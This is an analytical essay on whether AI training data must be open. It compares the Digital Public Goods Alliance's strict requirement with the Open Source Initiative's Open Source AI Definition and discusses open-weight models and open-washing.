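# Must an AI model's training data be open? The Digital Public Goods Alliance and the Open Source AI Definition

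## The alliance, its standard and the decision to require open training data

A digital public good (DPG) is open software, an open dataset, open content or an open AI system that the Digital Public Goods Alliance has checked against its standard and listed in a public registry. The idea comes from the United Nations, where a panel convened by the Secretary-General called in June 2019 for closer cooperation on data and shared digital tools. The aim was to speed progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's 2030 targets on matters such as poverty, health and education. Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and the Indian think tank iSPIRT responded by starting the alliance late that year (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*).

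The members of the Digital Public Goods Alliance are governments, international bodies, non-profits and companies. A small Secretariat maintains the standard and reviews applications. In November 2026, the month Kenya and Kazakhstan joined, the alliance had 60 members and 259 listed goods, most of them software. A listing is a form of recognition with no legal force, but it can bring further support, and it helps ministries and funders find tools they are free to adopt, adapt and pass on.

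Since 2025 the alliance has accepted an AI system only if its developers publish all the data they trained it on under an open licence. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the usual definition of open source software, is less strict. Its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) of October 2024 allows developers who cannot share the data to describe it in detail instead. Both organisations want AI that people can use, study, change and share, but they disagree about how much of that is possible without the data.

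### Nine indicators, pass or fail

The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Digital Public Goods Standard* began as a list of 51 indicators, which the alliance tried out on reading projects for young children. It now has nine indicators.

| Indicator | What an applicant must show |
|---|---|
| 1. SDG relevance | How the product helps with at least one goal |
| 2. Open licence | An approved licence for the type of material |
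| 3. Clear ownership | Who owns the product |
| 4. Platform independence | Open substitutes for any closed part the product cannot run without |
| 5. Documentation | Enough for a technical person new to the product to run it |
| 6. Data extraction | A way to move non-personal data in and out in a non-proprietary format |
| 7. Privacy and law | Compliance with privacy law and other applicable law |
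| 8. Standards and best practices | Which ones the product follows |
| 9. Do no harm by design | Safeguards for personal data and against illegal content and harassment |

A product must meet all nine indicators to be a DPG. Reviewers assess only the design of the core product, so a system keeps its listing even if a government deploys it badly. The Secretariat reviews every listed good each year and archives those that no longer comply, under the policy described in the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Digital Public Goods Standard* (2024).

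The Standard Council handles changes to the standard. According to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Digital Public Goods Standard Governance*, the rules in force in December 2024, the council consists of Secretariat staff, with the chief operations officer, the chief technology officer and the standards lead at its core. It decides by consensus and votes only to break a deadlock. Anyone may propose a change on GitHub, the code-hosting site where the alliance keeps the standard's text. The public then has one week to comment on minor fixes, three weeks on larger changes and four weeks on changes to core principles. The chief executive must approve a fundamental change before public comment begins, and also considers appeals against the council's decisions.

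The Digital Public Goods Alliance uses a council of staff for the sake of neutrality. This reasoning has some merit, since no member with a product to certify has a vote. But it also means that the same people write a rule and weigh the objections to it. Under the alliance's early-2023 rules, its Governance Board had a week to veto a fundamental change. The later rules contain no such step.

### The parts of an AI system

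Most AI systems today learn from examples. Developers collect training data, which may be text, images, recordings or patient records, and write code to clean the data and run the training. They choose an architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that turns an input into an output. Training then adjusts the weights, the numbers inside that arrangement, until the outputs fit the examples well enough. A finished system also needs code to run the model and an interface for its users.

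An outsider who has a model's architecture, its weights and the code that runs them can use the model and adapt it by training it further, but cannot check what it learned from or retrain it from scratch. *AI systems as digital public goods* (Mirón Torres, 2025) explains that the alliance therefore reviews data, code and model as separate components. The alliance defines the data component to include validation and testing sets as well as training sets.

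A programmer with a program's source code has more or less everything needed to study, change and rebuild it. A trained model has no exact equivalent of source code. The data alone is not enough to reproduce the model, and the weights, which people do edit and build on, are nearly unreadable. People can therefore disagree in good faith about whether data is the true "source" of a model or only one of its ingredients, and much of the argument over the alliance's rule is about that question.

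"Available" data can also mean several things. Open training data, the only kind the alliance accepts, is data that anyone can obtain, use, change and share under an open licence. Accessible data is data that people can see or obtain, free or for a fee, with no guarantee that they may reuse it or pass it on. Google Earth is the usual example: many developers build AI products on its imagery because it is free to view, but Google sets the terms of reuse. Gated data is available only to approved people or on set conditions. MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records heavily used in medical research, is available only to people who complete a training course and accept a special licence.

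### A rule that began as a stopgap

In early 2023, the standard had no clause on training data. Its licensing indicator covered software, content and datasets, and reviewers had to work out for themselves what made an AI model open.

The question had already come up in public in November 2022, when a GitHub user, iperdomo (2022), asked in *Sources of Open AI models must also be open?* whether the data behind an open model had to be open as well. The user gave two difficult cases. One was a speech recogniser trained on children's voices, where releasing the recordings would require elaborate parental consent. The other was a set of models that used Google search trends and NASA data for which no open alternative existed. A commenter called jwflory did not see how anyone could discuss an openly licensed model if the data behind it was proprietary or restricted, but another could imagine listing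 an open source library even if its makers had trained it on proprietary data. A third reported that a candidate for listing relied on MIMIC-III, which was behind a login wall.

The most detailed objection came from jaanli, who taught at the University of Tartu in Estonia and worked with ClinicalBERT, an openly licensed language model for medical records. The objection was that requiring all training data to be public would exclude models trained on patient records that cannot be shared. Estonia had 414 residents of African descent in 2011, by the count jaanli cited, so its doctors see few patients with conditions such as sickle cell anaemia. They cannot ask a New York hospital for its records, but they can use a model trained on such records. A large American research programme held records for up to 78,040 people who described themselves as Black or African American.

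This argument makes a strong case that models trained on private records are useful. It is weaker as an objection to a certification rule, because an Estonian hospital can use ClinicalBERT whether or not the alliance lists it. Without a listing, the developers would lose recognition and any funding or adoption it brings. That loss matters, but less than patients going without care.

In May 2023 Ricardo Mirón of the Secretariat replied on the thread with the requirements reviewers were applying. The model's code needed an open source licence, the training datasets had to be public under an approved open data licence, and developers should train only on those datasets. Reviewers were therefore using this strict rule two years before the alliance reopened submissions under its updated standard.

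The Digital Public Goods Alliance meant the requirement for open training data to be temporary. Its 2023 discussion paper, *Core Considerations for Exploring AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, applies the requirement "as long as there is no formal definition of open-source AI". The alliance wanted AI systems to be reproducible and platform independent, but conceded that many AI products would fail the requirement because of where their data came from or because privacy law kept it closed. It also said that AI systems may create less public value if their datasets are not openly available, but that insisting on full openness would leave only a limited number of systems to list as digital public goods.

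### From tiers to a single line

The discussion paper came out of the Community of Practice, a group of more than 50 people that the alliance and UNICEF had convened in spring 2023 to advise on AI. Its members came from UN agencies, universities, Google, Creative Commons and campaign groups, and two were from the OSI.

The group first proposed judging each component by a different standard. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Exploring a Gradient Approach to the Openness of AI System Components* (October 2023) required code to be fully open source but allowed developers to release the model itself under a licence that forbade harmful uses. The requirements for data were the loosest. A fully open dataset was best, but a developer could instead offer a sample, a synthetic dataset modelled on the original, hosted access to the full set, or a dataset under a licence that restricted its use.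 The group called these options "aspirational openness". In every case, developers had to describe the data's origin, structure and processing.

The group had two arguments for being lenient about training data. First, few people could afford to reproduce a large model, so being able to reproduce one exactly was worth little. Second, safety evaluators need the weights and the architecture, but they mostly need to understand the data, which does not always require access to the full set. The second argument holds for testing how a model behaves. It is weaker for questions such as whether a test set leaked into the training data or whose records the developers used, because a developer's summary is a poor substitute for inspecting the data. The group itself recognized a further weakness, that a developer who could publish everything might publish only a sample because the rules allowed it.

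When the group presented its tiers to alliance members in Addis Ababa, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) was unconvinced. Someone in the audience warned that a sliding scale for AI would lead to one for software, and the OSI's *DPGA members engage in Open Source AI Definition workshop* endorsed the concern, pointing to the spread of "quasi-open-source" licences. The members did not all favour open data. In a workshop the OSI ran that day, one of seven small groups suggested that developers need not make all their data available, citing privacy. This is weak evidence of what members wanted, since only about 40 people attended and few knew how AI systems are built.

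By August 2024 the group had dropped the tiers. Gimpel's *Community of Practice Recommendations for Assessing AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* summarises its recommendations, which were to treat an AI model as open if it met the OSAID, then still a draft, and as not open otherwise. The main reason was that the DPG Standard yields a yes or a no, so a scale of openness does not fit into it. Some members still wanted a component-by-component record alongside the verdict, using the Model Openness Framework (MOF), a Linux Foundation scheme that sorts models into three classes by how many components their developers release.

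Many in the group were unhappy that tying the test to the OSAID would let some data stay closed. They doubted that a system with withheld data was truly open, and thought the alliance would waste a chance to press for more. The compromise was to ask for as much data as possible beyond what the OSI required, whether as open subsets, a sample, synthetic data, or instructions for obtaining gated access. Gimpel acknowledges that the group never reached full consensus.

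The group reversed its previous year's position on "responsible AI" licences, which let anyone use a model except for listed harmful purposes. These licences conflict with the freedom to use open source work for any purpose. They are also hard to enforce, and members feared that developers would rely on them in place of proper safety work. The group proposed a mandatory risk assessment and a guide to responsible use instead.

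### The October 2024 statement

The recommendations did not bind the Standard Council, which went further on data. The OSI released version 1.0 of the OSAID on 28 October 2024. The next day Nordhaug (2024), the alliance's chief executive, announced in *The Role of Open Data in AI systems as Digital Public Goods* that the council would propose to "continue requiring open training data". Reviewers had been requiring it since at least 2023, but as a stopgap until someone defined open source AI. The alliance kept the rule after the OSI published its definition, and so had to defend it on its merits.

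Nordhaug gave three reasons, some stronger than others. The clearest concerns the alliance's other listings. Datasets can also be DPGs, and the alliance had recently stopped accepting datasets and content without fully open licences; until then it had allowed content that barred commercial use. Accepting AI systems with closed data would have held them to a looser standard than datasets, and Nordhaug feared that this would undermine open data as a category. The OSI had endorsed much the same argument in Addis Ababa, where the fear was that leniency on AI would weaken the rule for software, but here the argument counted against the OSI's own definition.

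Nordhaug also argued that training data has to be included because DPGs differ from other open source products in their SDG relevance, platform independence and harm prevention by design. Nordhaug did not explain the connection in the statement. The link to platform independence is easy to see. If only the original developer holds the data, only that developer can rebuild the model, and users depend on the developer in the way indicator 4 is supposed to prevent. The link to harm prevention is plausible but contested, because the Community of Practice had argued in 2023 that outsiders can evaluate a model's safety without the full data. A link to SDG relevance is hard to see, since a model that detects crop disease is as relevant to hunger with closed data as with open data.

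The last reason was timing. Nordhaug wanted to understand the emerging tools for consent, licensing and data governance, and to hear more from the "global majority", roughly the people of Africa, Asia and Latin America, about how much open data matters to the AI they want built. The alliance might allow exceptions later. A certifier has some reason to start with a strict rule, since tightening a looser one later would mean removing products from its list. But the people Nordhaug wanted to hear from may well have the most to gain from exceptions, for instance for health records or recordings of children, and they would go without those benefits while the alliance waits.

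The proposal was posted on GitHub on 5 November 2024 for four weeks, the period reserved for changes to core principles. By then the chief executive had already argued for it in public. Mirón Torres writes that the council considered the comments carefully, but does not report what they were or whether any changed the text, so the older GitHub thread remains the better guide to what outsiders thought. Mirón Torres names Open Future, Creative Commons and the Open Knowledge Foundation as examples of members consulted on AI. All three work on open knowledge and data, which may help to explain why the integrity of open data was given so much weight.

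The alliance began taking AI submissions under the new rules on 21 May 2025. It presented the rules as compatible with Open Science, the top class of the MOF. Less than a year earlier, however, the Community of Practice had observed that the DPG Standard was not rooted in open science and was concerned with real-world usefulness.

Nordhaug had accepted that fewer AI systems might qualify if the alliance required open training data, and Mirón Torres called the requirement "a high bar". A year later, when the data clause was under review, Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) wrote more bluntly in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs* that some useful systems trained on sensitive data would not meet the requirement.

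## What each test demands of training data

For the alliance to list an AI system, developers must release each component on the terms that Mirón Torres sets out.

| Component | What developers must release | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Every dataset they used to train, validate or test the system | A licence that conforms to the Open Definition |
| Code | Code for preparing data, training, validation and testing; code for running the model, with its libraries and tools | An OSI-approved licence |
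| Architecture | The type of model, its layers and structure | An OSI-approved licence |
| Weights and other parameters | The learned numbers and the relevant settings | Terms that conform to the Open Source Definition |

The Open Knowledge Foundation's Open Definition sets roughly the same standard for data that the OSI's Open Source Definition sets for software. A conforming licence lets anyone use, change and share the material for any purpose, and may at most require them to credit the source or keep the same terms. A licence that bars commercial use does not conform. The rule for weights refers to "terms" rather than a licence because lawyers have not settled whether copyright covers weights.

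Developers use validation data to choose settings during training and test data to evaluate the finished model. The rule covers both, so a team that trained on open images but measured accuracy on private ones would fail it.

Developers must also document the data, in any format they like. The documentation must at least cover where the data came from, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, how many records there are, what each field means and any known limitations. A similar document for the model covers its intended uses, performance, weaknesses and biases, and developers must explain how they tested for harm and what they did about it. They must provide all of this in addition to the data itself.

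### Why a download is not enough

A photograph on a web page is accessible but usually not open, though training on it may still be lawful. EU copyright law has an exception that lets developers train on copyrighted works but not redistribute them, as the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) points out. A second team could perhaps download the same photographs and train on them, but it could not correct the labels and publish the improved set. Allowing this is one of the main purposes of an open licence.

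Web pages also disappear. If the data has an open licence, anyone may keep and host a copy, so the model's users do not depend on one website staying up.

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which 72% of the datasets on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and data, had no licence. Some would pass the alliance's test if their owners added one. Others contain material that their uploaders had no right to license.

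### The OSAID and its four kinds of data

The OSAID starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To exercise them, people need what the Open Source Initiative (OSI) calls the "preferred form" for making modifications. For ordinary software this is the source code a programmer would edit, but the OSI decided that for machine learning it is code, parameters and data information together.

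Developers must publish the complete code they used to process and filter the data and to train, test and run the model, including the settings. They must release the weights on OSI-approved terms. Checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved partway through training, appear only as an example of what a release might include.

Data information is a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. It must cover where all the training data came from and how developers obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered it. Developers must also list the public data and the data that third parties supply, and explain how to get each, even if it costs money. The OSAID does not define "substantially equivalent" or name anyone to judge whether a system meets that standard.

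The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four kinds, all of which developers may use.

| Kind of data | What others can do with it | What developers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Copy, change and reshare it | The data itself |
| Public | Inspect it for as long as it stays available | Full details of where to find it, and a description in case it disappears |
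| Obtainable | Get it from a supplier, perhaps for a fee | Full details of where to get it, and a description |
| Unshareable | Nothing, for a reason the developers can explain, such as privacy | A description detailed enough for others to build a matching dataset of their own |

The first row is stricter than the definition. The FAQ requires developers to share open data, but the OSAID's text requires only a list of public data and where to obtain it. If the data is already online under an open licence, a link probably satisfies both. The difference matters when a developer owns a dataset and could lawfully publish it but chooses not to. That developer fails under the FAQ, although a full description may be enough under the definition's text. The OSI has since been inconsistent about this. Its 2025 report allows a description where developers cannot distribute the data, while its *Open Weights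 Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes the requirement as either the data or a detailed account of it.

### One malaria classifier, three sets of images

Suppose a team trains a model from scratch to spot malaria parasites in microscope images of blood. The team publishes its code and weights on open terms, documents everything and meets the rest of the DPG Standard. Only the source of the images varies. Neither organisation has ruled on this hypothetical case, so the verdicts come from applying their published requirements.

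| Images used for training and testing | The alliance's test | The OSAID |
|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed images | Pass | Pass |
| A purchased dataset that buyers may not share | Fail | Pass, if the team describes it fully and explains where to buy it |
| Patient records that the hospital cannot share | Fail | Probably pass, if the description lets another hospital build an equivalent model |

The purchased dataset passes the OSAID because other people can buy it too. The OSI compares such data to a part you have to buy to build an open hardware design. The comparison holds as long as the part stays on sale at a price people can afford, and a district clinic may not be able to afford what a university paid. This version can still fail, because the OSAID requires an account of how the images were labelled, and the team cannot supply one if the seller treats that information as a trade secret.

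The patient records are harder to judge. The team could describe the patients' ages and region, the stain, the microscope and how two technicians labelled each slide, and a hospital elsewhere could then collect its own images in the same way. But if that hospital mostly sees a different species of malaria parasite, it could follow every step and still end up with a model that misses infections the original would catch. It is unclear whether the two models would be substantially equivalent, hence the "probably" in the table.

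The alliance would reject a system trained on 10,000 open images and 50 from patient records, because it requires every image to be open. The team could easily fix this by dropping the 50 images and retraining, since a small classifier takes little computing power to train. The team would lose much more if those images were its only examples of a rare parasite.

### Why one pass should imply the other

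A system that meets the alliance's component rules should also meet the OSAID. The alliance's code and architecture requirements cover everything on the OSI's list. Its terms for weights must conform to the Open Source Definition, the standard the OSI uses to approve terms. A skilled person with every dataset and all the code can build an equivalent model, and the compulsory documentation supplies most of the description the OSAID requires. Small gaps could remain. For example, the OSI wants data information itself to be on approved terms, and a developer might forget to license a datasheet but could fix that in an afternoon.

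A model can meet the Open Source AI Definition without meeting the DPG Standard, as the second and third versions of the classifier show. The OSI accepts this, and its FAQ cites the DPG Standard as an example of stricter requirements that others may build on top of the definition.

The organisations also differ in who checks that a system complies. The OSI does not review individual AI systems, so a developer that claims to meet the OSAID is relying on its own assessment. The alliance reviews each application, and Mirón Torres presents that process as a way to check a system against several definitions of openness at once. For a ministry choosing software, this review may matter more than the difference between the two definitions.

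### Where the tests sit on the Model Openness Framework

The three classes of the Model Openness Framework (MOF) draw on 17 components, and each class includes everything in the one below. White and colleagues designed the framework partly to stop developers from calling a model "open" without specifying which parts they had released.

| Class | What it adds |
|---|---|
| III. Open Model | Architecture, final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and short documents describing the model and data |
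| II. Open Tooling | Code for training, running and evaluating the model, evaluation data, and supporting libraries |
| I. Open Science | Training datasets, code for preparing the data, a research paper and intermediate checkpoints |

The alliance's test is close to Class I, since both require the training data. The alliance describes its rule as compatible with Class I, which is correct because one release can satisfy both. Gimpel and Mirón Torres go further and equate the alliance's threshold with Class I, the Open Science tier, which is not quite right. The MOF generally requires an open licence for every component, but its description of Class I allows raw training datasets to come under "any license or unlicensed". A model trained on scraped web pages could therefore reach Class I, if its developers published the pages, and still fail the alliance's test. A model can also pass the alliance's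 test without reaching Class I, which asks for a research paper and intermediate checkpoints that are not on the alliance's component list.

The OSAID fits no single class. It requires the training code of Class II and the data-preparation code of Class I, and its data information requirement goes beyond the short data document in Class III. But it requires neither the training data nor the evaluation data. The malaria classifier built on patient records could reach Class II only if the team had tested it on images it could release or on a standard public benchmark.

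### The dispute over the missing data

The OSAID drew criticism as soon as it came out. FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) lists the lack of an open-data requirement among the main complaints, along with doubts that "open source" can apply to AI at all. FOSS Force reported in 2026 that Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, thinks simply applying that definition to AI would work better.

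The critics' case is strongest on the freedom to study. A description of the data contains only what the developers noticed and chose to write down. If the malaria classifier keeps missing parasites at an early stage of infection, an engineer will want to check the training images to see whether the technicians who labelled them missed those parasites too. A description of the labelling procedure will not show this, and nobody outside the project can confirm that the description is accurate without the images.

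In a September 2026 article, the OSI praises a study that needed open training data. Researchers inserted new information into the training data of Olmo, a language model from the non-profit Ai2, and watched the model memorise or forget it. They used the full training dataset and saved checkpoints. The OSI says the study was possible because Olmo is open source AI. But a model can meet the OSAID with a description in place of withheld data, and nobody could have run this study on such a model.

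The critics' case is weaker on modifying and rebuilding, since people can adapt a model by further training without the original data. The OSI adds that even a model's creators struggle to reproduce it exactly, and that volunteers who analysed existing systems during the drafting rated training and data-processing code as more important for modification than the data. I would not rely too heavily on the volunteers' view because they were model developers, as Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) notes.

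 An auditor might have ranked the components differently.

The OSI replies mainly that the law can prevent developers from publishing training data. Patients may agree to let a hospital train a model on their scans without agreeing to have the scans published. Works in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another, and large datasets nearly always contain some copyrighted material by accident. The OSI argues that if openness required releasing all the data, open source AI would shrink to a tiny niche and would hardly exist in medicine.

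This shows that some developers cannot publish their data, but it does not settle what to call their models. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to control their software, would call a medical model with private data "nonfree" but accepts that using it could be "ethically excusable" (quoted in Maffulli, 2025, *Open Source and AI*). On that view, the hospital could keep its model but would lose the label. The label has some legal value, since the EU's AI Act exempts open source AI from certain duties. But Open Future points out that the Act does not require open training data, so a stricter OSI definition would not by itself take that exemption away from the hospital.

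The medical argument also doesn't justify everything the OSAID allows. It supports withholding patient records, but not a dataset that the developer could publish but prefers to keep private. In May 2026, the G7 (2026) set out a narrower exception in a non-binding statement on AI openness. Its "Open Source AI" category lets developers provide data information instead of training data only where sharing the data is legally or technically impossible. A separate category, "Open Source AI with Open Data", requires the full training data. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped draft the statement, acknowledges that it restricts the exception. The G7 wording addresses the medical objection, but leaves unclear whether a contract that the developer chose to sign, as with the purchased malaria images, makes sharing "legally impossible".

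The size of the niche would depend on the field. Open Future judged in 2024 that openly licensed material was too scarce and too uniform to train large general-purpose models. A year later, the OSI reported that more open training sets were appearing, including the Common Pile from the research group EleutherAI. A malaria classifier needs far less data than a chatbot, and its makers may be able to commission open images.

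Neither test gives developers much reason to share sensitive data under supervision. *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025) recommends arrangements such as data trusts, in which a steward grants access on agreed conditions. A hospital that set up a data trust would still fail the alliance's test, and it could pass the OSAID's test without one, just by describing its data. Mirón Torres was one of the experts who helped design the paper, so the alliance knew of the alternative when it wrote its rule.

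The OSI has talked about revising the OSAID but has not done so. Maffulli, then its executive director, planned to collect objections in 2025 and fix the major problems by the last quarter of 2026. He left in October 2025, and the OSI named Duane O'Brien as his permanent successor in 2026. In October 2026 it began a series of small discussion meetings on the definition's future, which the OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) describes as a way to find where people agree and disagree. The OSI's website still listed version 1.0 on 1 December 2026, when the organization published *ATO 2026* (2026).

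## Open-weight models and the charge of open-washing

The argument over withheld data is about developers who publish nearly everything else. Developers of the best-known "open" models publish far less, letting anyone download the weights but keeping the training data, and often the training code, private. Critics accuse a company of open-washing when it markets such an open-weight model as open source, or when a licence restricts what people may do with the model.

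Users can run an open-weight model and fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). But weights alone do not make a model transparent or reproducible, as *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) points out.

### What developers gain

A company that calls its model open source benefits from the goodwill programmers have built around open source software. According to *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University, argue that companies want the reputation and users that come with the term without following its rules. The AI Act's exemptions can also give these companies a legal advantage.

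Developers also get free engineering from outsiders. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei announced support for running the model on Huawei chips after Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the weights in November 2026. But Moonshot calls the model "open-weight", not open source. Outsiders help because they can download the weights, whatever the company calls the model. Goodwill and legal relief depend more on the "open source" label, so they are the likelier motives for using it too loosely.

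### Two separate faults

The charge of open-washing often mixes two complaints: that the licence forbids some uses or users, and that the developer has not released the material used for training. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) includes both.

An open licence and openness about training data don't always go together. The French company Mistral released its Mistral 3 models in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence, but without the training data. The European Open Source AI Index, which Dingemanse and Liesenfeld founded, called the family "lightweight on openness". By contrast, the BigScience research workshop documented the training data for its 2022 language model, BLOOM, at length, but released the model under a "responsible AI" licence that bans a list of uses.

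A restrictive licence mainly hurts businesses that want to sell a service built on the model, while missing data hurts auditors, researchers and anyone who wants to rebuild the model. A company can fix a licence by changing its terms, but it may be unable to release the missing data if it trained on material it has no right to pass on.

The G7 statement of May 2026 reserves "Open Weights AI" for models under an open source licence and uses "Weights Available AI" for those with commercial, geographical or other restrictions. Neither label requires developers to release training data. Companies use "open-weight" more loosely, and several models they sell under that name would count only as "weights available".

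### What the surveys found

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse carried out the best-known survey, *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024). They rated more than 45 text and image systems whose makers claimed some openness on 14 dimensions, including training data, documentation, licensing and means of access. Many of the systems were "open weight" at best, although the term "open source" was widely used.

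The survey grew out of a public comparison that the two researchers had started in July 2023. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) explain that it soon covered more than 50 models from over 25 providers, and that few people wanted to read a table that size. They designed the European Open Source AI Index to answer narrower questions, such as which models suit a classroom. The index, last updated in August 2026, rates the data used to train the base model separately from the data used to turn it into a finished product. This is useful because a developer may publish one and withhold the other.

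One of the index's case studies concerns Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss privacy company Proton. In 2025 Proton advertised Lumo's code as "fully open source". Elsewhere it said only that Lumo was based on open source language models, and Dingemanse (2025) complained that readers had to guess which ones. A customer could easily mistake the claim about the app's code for a claim about the models.

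Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, started an Openness Index in December 2025. Ai2's OLMo family came first with a score of 89 (Artificial Analysis, 2025), and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67. The index marks the licence and data disclosure separately, but the total does not show on which of them a model lost points, so a buyer who needs to audit the data should look at the separate marks.

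These surveys are good evidence that the word "open" is a poor guide to how much developers disclose, but they do not measure whether anyone was misled. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that members knew what was missing and argued about the absent data, code and licence terms, but cared more about whether a model was useful and under their own control. However, people who run language models at home for fun are unusually well informed. An official choosing software for a health ministry is more likely to take the label "open source" literally.

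### Llama, Kimi and OLMo under both tests

The OSI has rejected Llama's licence and described OLMo as open source AI. The other verdicts in the table are inferences from the published rules, not rulings by either organisation.

| Model | The alliance's test | The OSAID |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.x (Meta) | Fail, on licence and data | Fail, on licence |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | Fail, on data and probably licence | Fail unless Moonshot describes the data in full; probably fail on licence |
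| OLMo 3 (Ai2) | Unclear: depends on rights in the web text | Pass |

Llama is the simplest case. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* rejects the Llama 3.x licences under the Open Source Definition and adds that the OSAID is not needed to do so. Critics object to Llama's restrictions on use and its exclusion of competitors. When Meta called Llama 2 open source in 2023, Maffulli replied that it had confused the term with "resources available to some users under some conditions". Both tests apply the Open Source Definition to the terms for weights, so Llama fails both regardless of its training data, which Meta has not published either.

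Meta has since changed its label. In October 2026 it released Muse Spark Open, which *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) calls "open-weight" throughout, but the licence is no freer. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) lists its conditions: products must display "Built with Muse", companies earning more than $20 million a month need a separate licence, and everyone must accept a policy on permitted uses. The conditions also cover the model's outputs. The new label does not suggest that the training data is open, but under the G7's terms the model would be "weights available".

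Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with a large amount of further training. The K3 licence allows almost anything, subject to two conditions. A company that sells access to language models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million a year, must sign an agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use. Very large commercial products must also display the name "Kimi K3". The first condition conflicts with the Open Source Definition, which does not allow a licence to single out a line of business. If K3.1 Pro has the same terms, it fails both tests because of its licence.

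The licence would make little difference to a ministry running Kimi K3 for its own staff, because internal use is exempt from both conditions. It could matter if the ministry hired a national telecoms company to host the model for other agencies. The data is the bigger obstacle, because Moonshot did not disclose K3's training datasets when it announced the model in July 2026. Any adequate account of K3.1 Pro would also have to cover those datasets.

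OLMo is the hardest case, although Ai2 publishes its weights, code and training data. Ai2 released Dolma, its main text collection, under the Open Data Commons Attribution License. That licence conforms to the Open Definition, but it covers rights in the collection as a whole, not the copyright in each work. Much of Dolma consists of web pages that other people wrote, and Ai2 cannot license rights it does not hold. The licence therefore does not give anyone permission to edit and republish a blogger's posts from the collection.

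Whether OLMo passes the alliance's test therefore depends on what counts as the dataset's licence. It passes if a conforming licence on the collection is enough, but fails if the text itself must be free to reuse, however much Ai2 has disclosed. The second reading fits the alliance's reasons better, since open data is meant to let people change and share the contents, although it would exclude one of the most transparent language models available.

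The same difficulty arises with *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a set of six language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The team released 380 checkpoints and 21.6 terabytes of training data, with the web text under a Creative Commons attribution licence. For the later stages of training, it provides the software that produced the data so that others can regenerate it. Providing the software probably doesn't meet the alliance's demand for every dataset, because a pipeline that writes text with a language model will rarely produce the same text twice. It should satisfy the OSAID, since working software is more informative than a description of it.

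### What open weights offer without the data

A clinic that runs a model on its own computers can keep its patients' notes in the building. The supplier cannot switch off a copy the clinic already has or raise its price. The G7 statement cites research by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which found that open-weight models offer good value for money and can make countries less dependent on foreign technology.

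Open weights also give people access to far stronger models than they could train themselves. Moonshot AI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming tasks, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A public body that insisted on open training data could not use Kimi K3.1 Pro, even if the requirement improved transparency.

Running a model locally is not always cheap, though. Muse Spark Open fits on two high-end desktop Macs with a terabyte of memory between them. Kimi K3 would not fit, because its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Most organisations that want a model of that size will rent it from a hosting company. They can change hosts, but they lose some of the privacy of running the model locally.

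Independence from the supplier has limits too. As Willison (2026) recounts, Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 only added a requirement that very large commercial users display the model's name. The K3 licence a year later added the condition on hosting businesses. People who had K2 could keep using it, but anyone who wanted K3, the better model, had to accept the new terms. Without the training data, K2's users could fine-tune it but could not build a successor from scratch.

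A company can therefore do something useful by releasing weights alone, even though this doesn't make the model open source. A good remedy for open-washing should let the company say accurately what it has done.

### Labels, scales and legal conditions

The OSI's remedy is the OSAID, which deals with both faults because it covers licences as well as data. But since the OSI does not review models, it can do little about a false claim except object, as it has to Llama's.

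The Open Source Alliance, which is not the body that certifies digital public goods, proposed a second label for models that fall short of open source. It published a draft definition in January 2025 and presented the final version at the AI Action Summit in Paris that February. *Open Weight Definition Aims to Prevent Open Source AI "Open Washing"* (2025) describes the label as a bridge between closed and open source AI for vendors who do not include training data. Sam Johnston, who convened the group, called open-weight models "indispensable tools for open innovation". A separate label lets those vendors advertise their models honestly. It is less useful if companies also apply it to models with restrictive licences, as Meta does, because buyers then still have to read the terms.

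Graded scales give more detail. The analyst firm RedMonk notes that the G7's four labels rest on five components, while the Model Openness Framework uses 17. The shorter scale is easier to put in a tender document, and the longer one is more useful to an engineer. Either can help a buyer who knows what the project needs.

The EU has instead set pass-or-fail conditions in law. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the obligations took effect. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, developers qualify for the open source exemptions only if they use a free and open source licence, do not make money from the model, and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. The guidelines are not binding,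 but the Commission's AI Office will base its enforcement on them.

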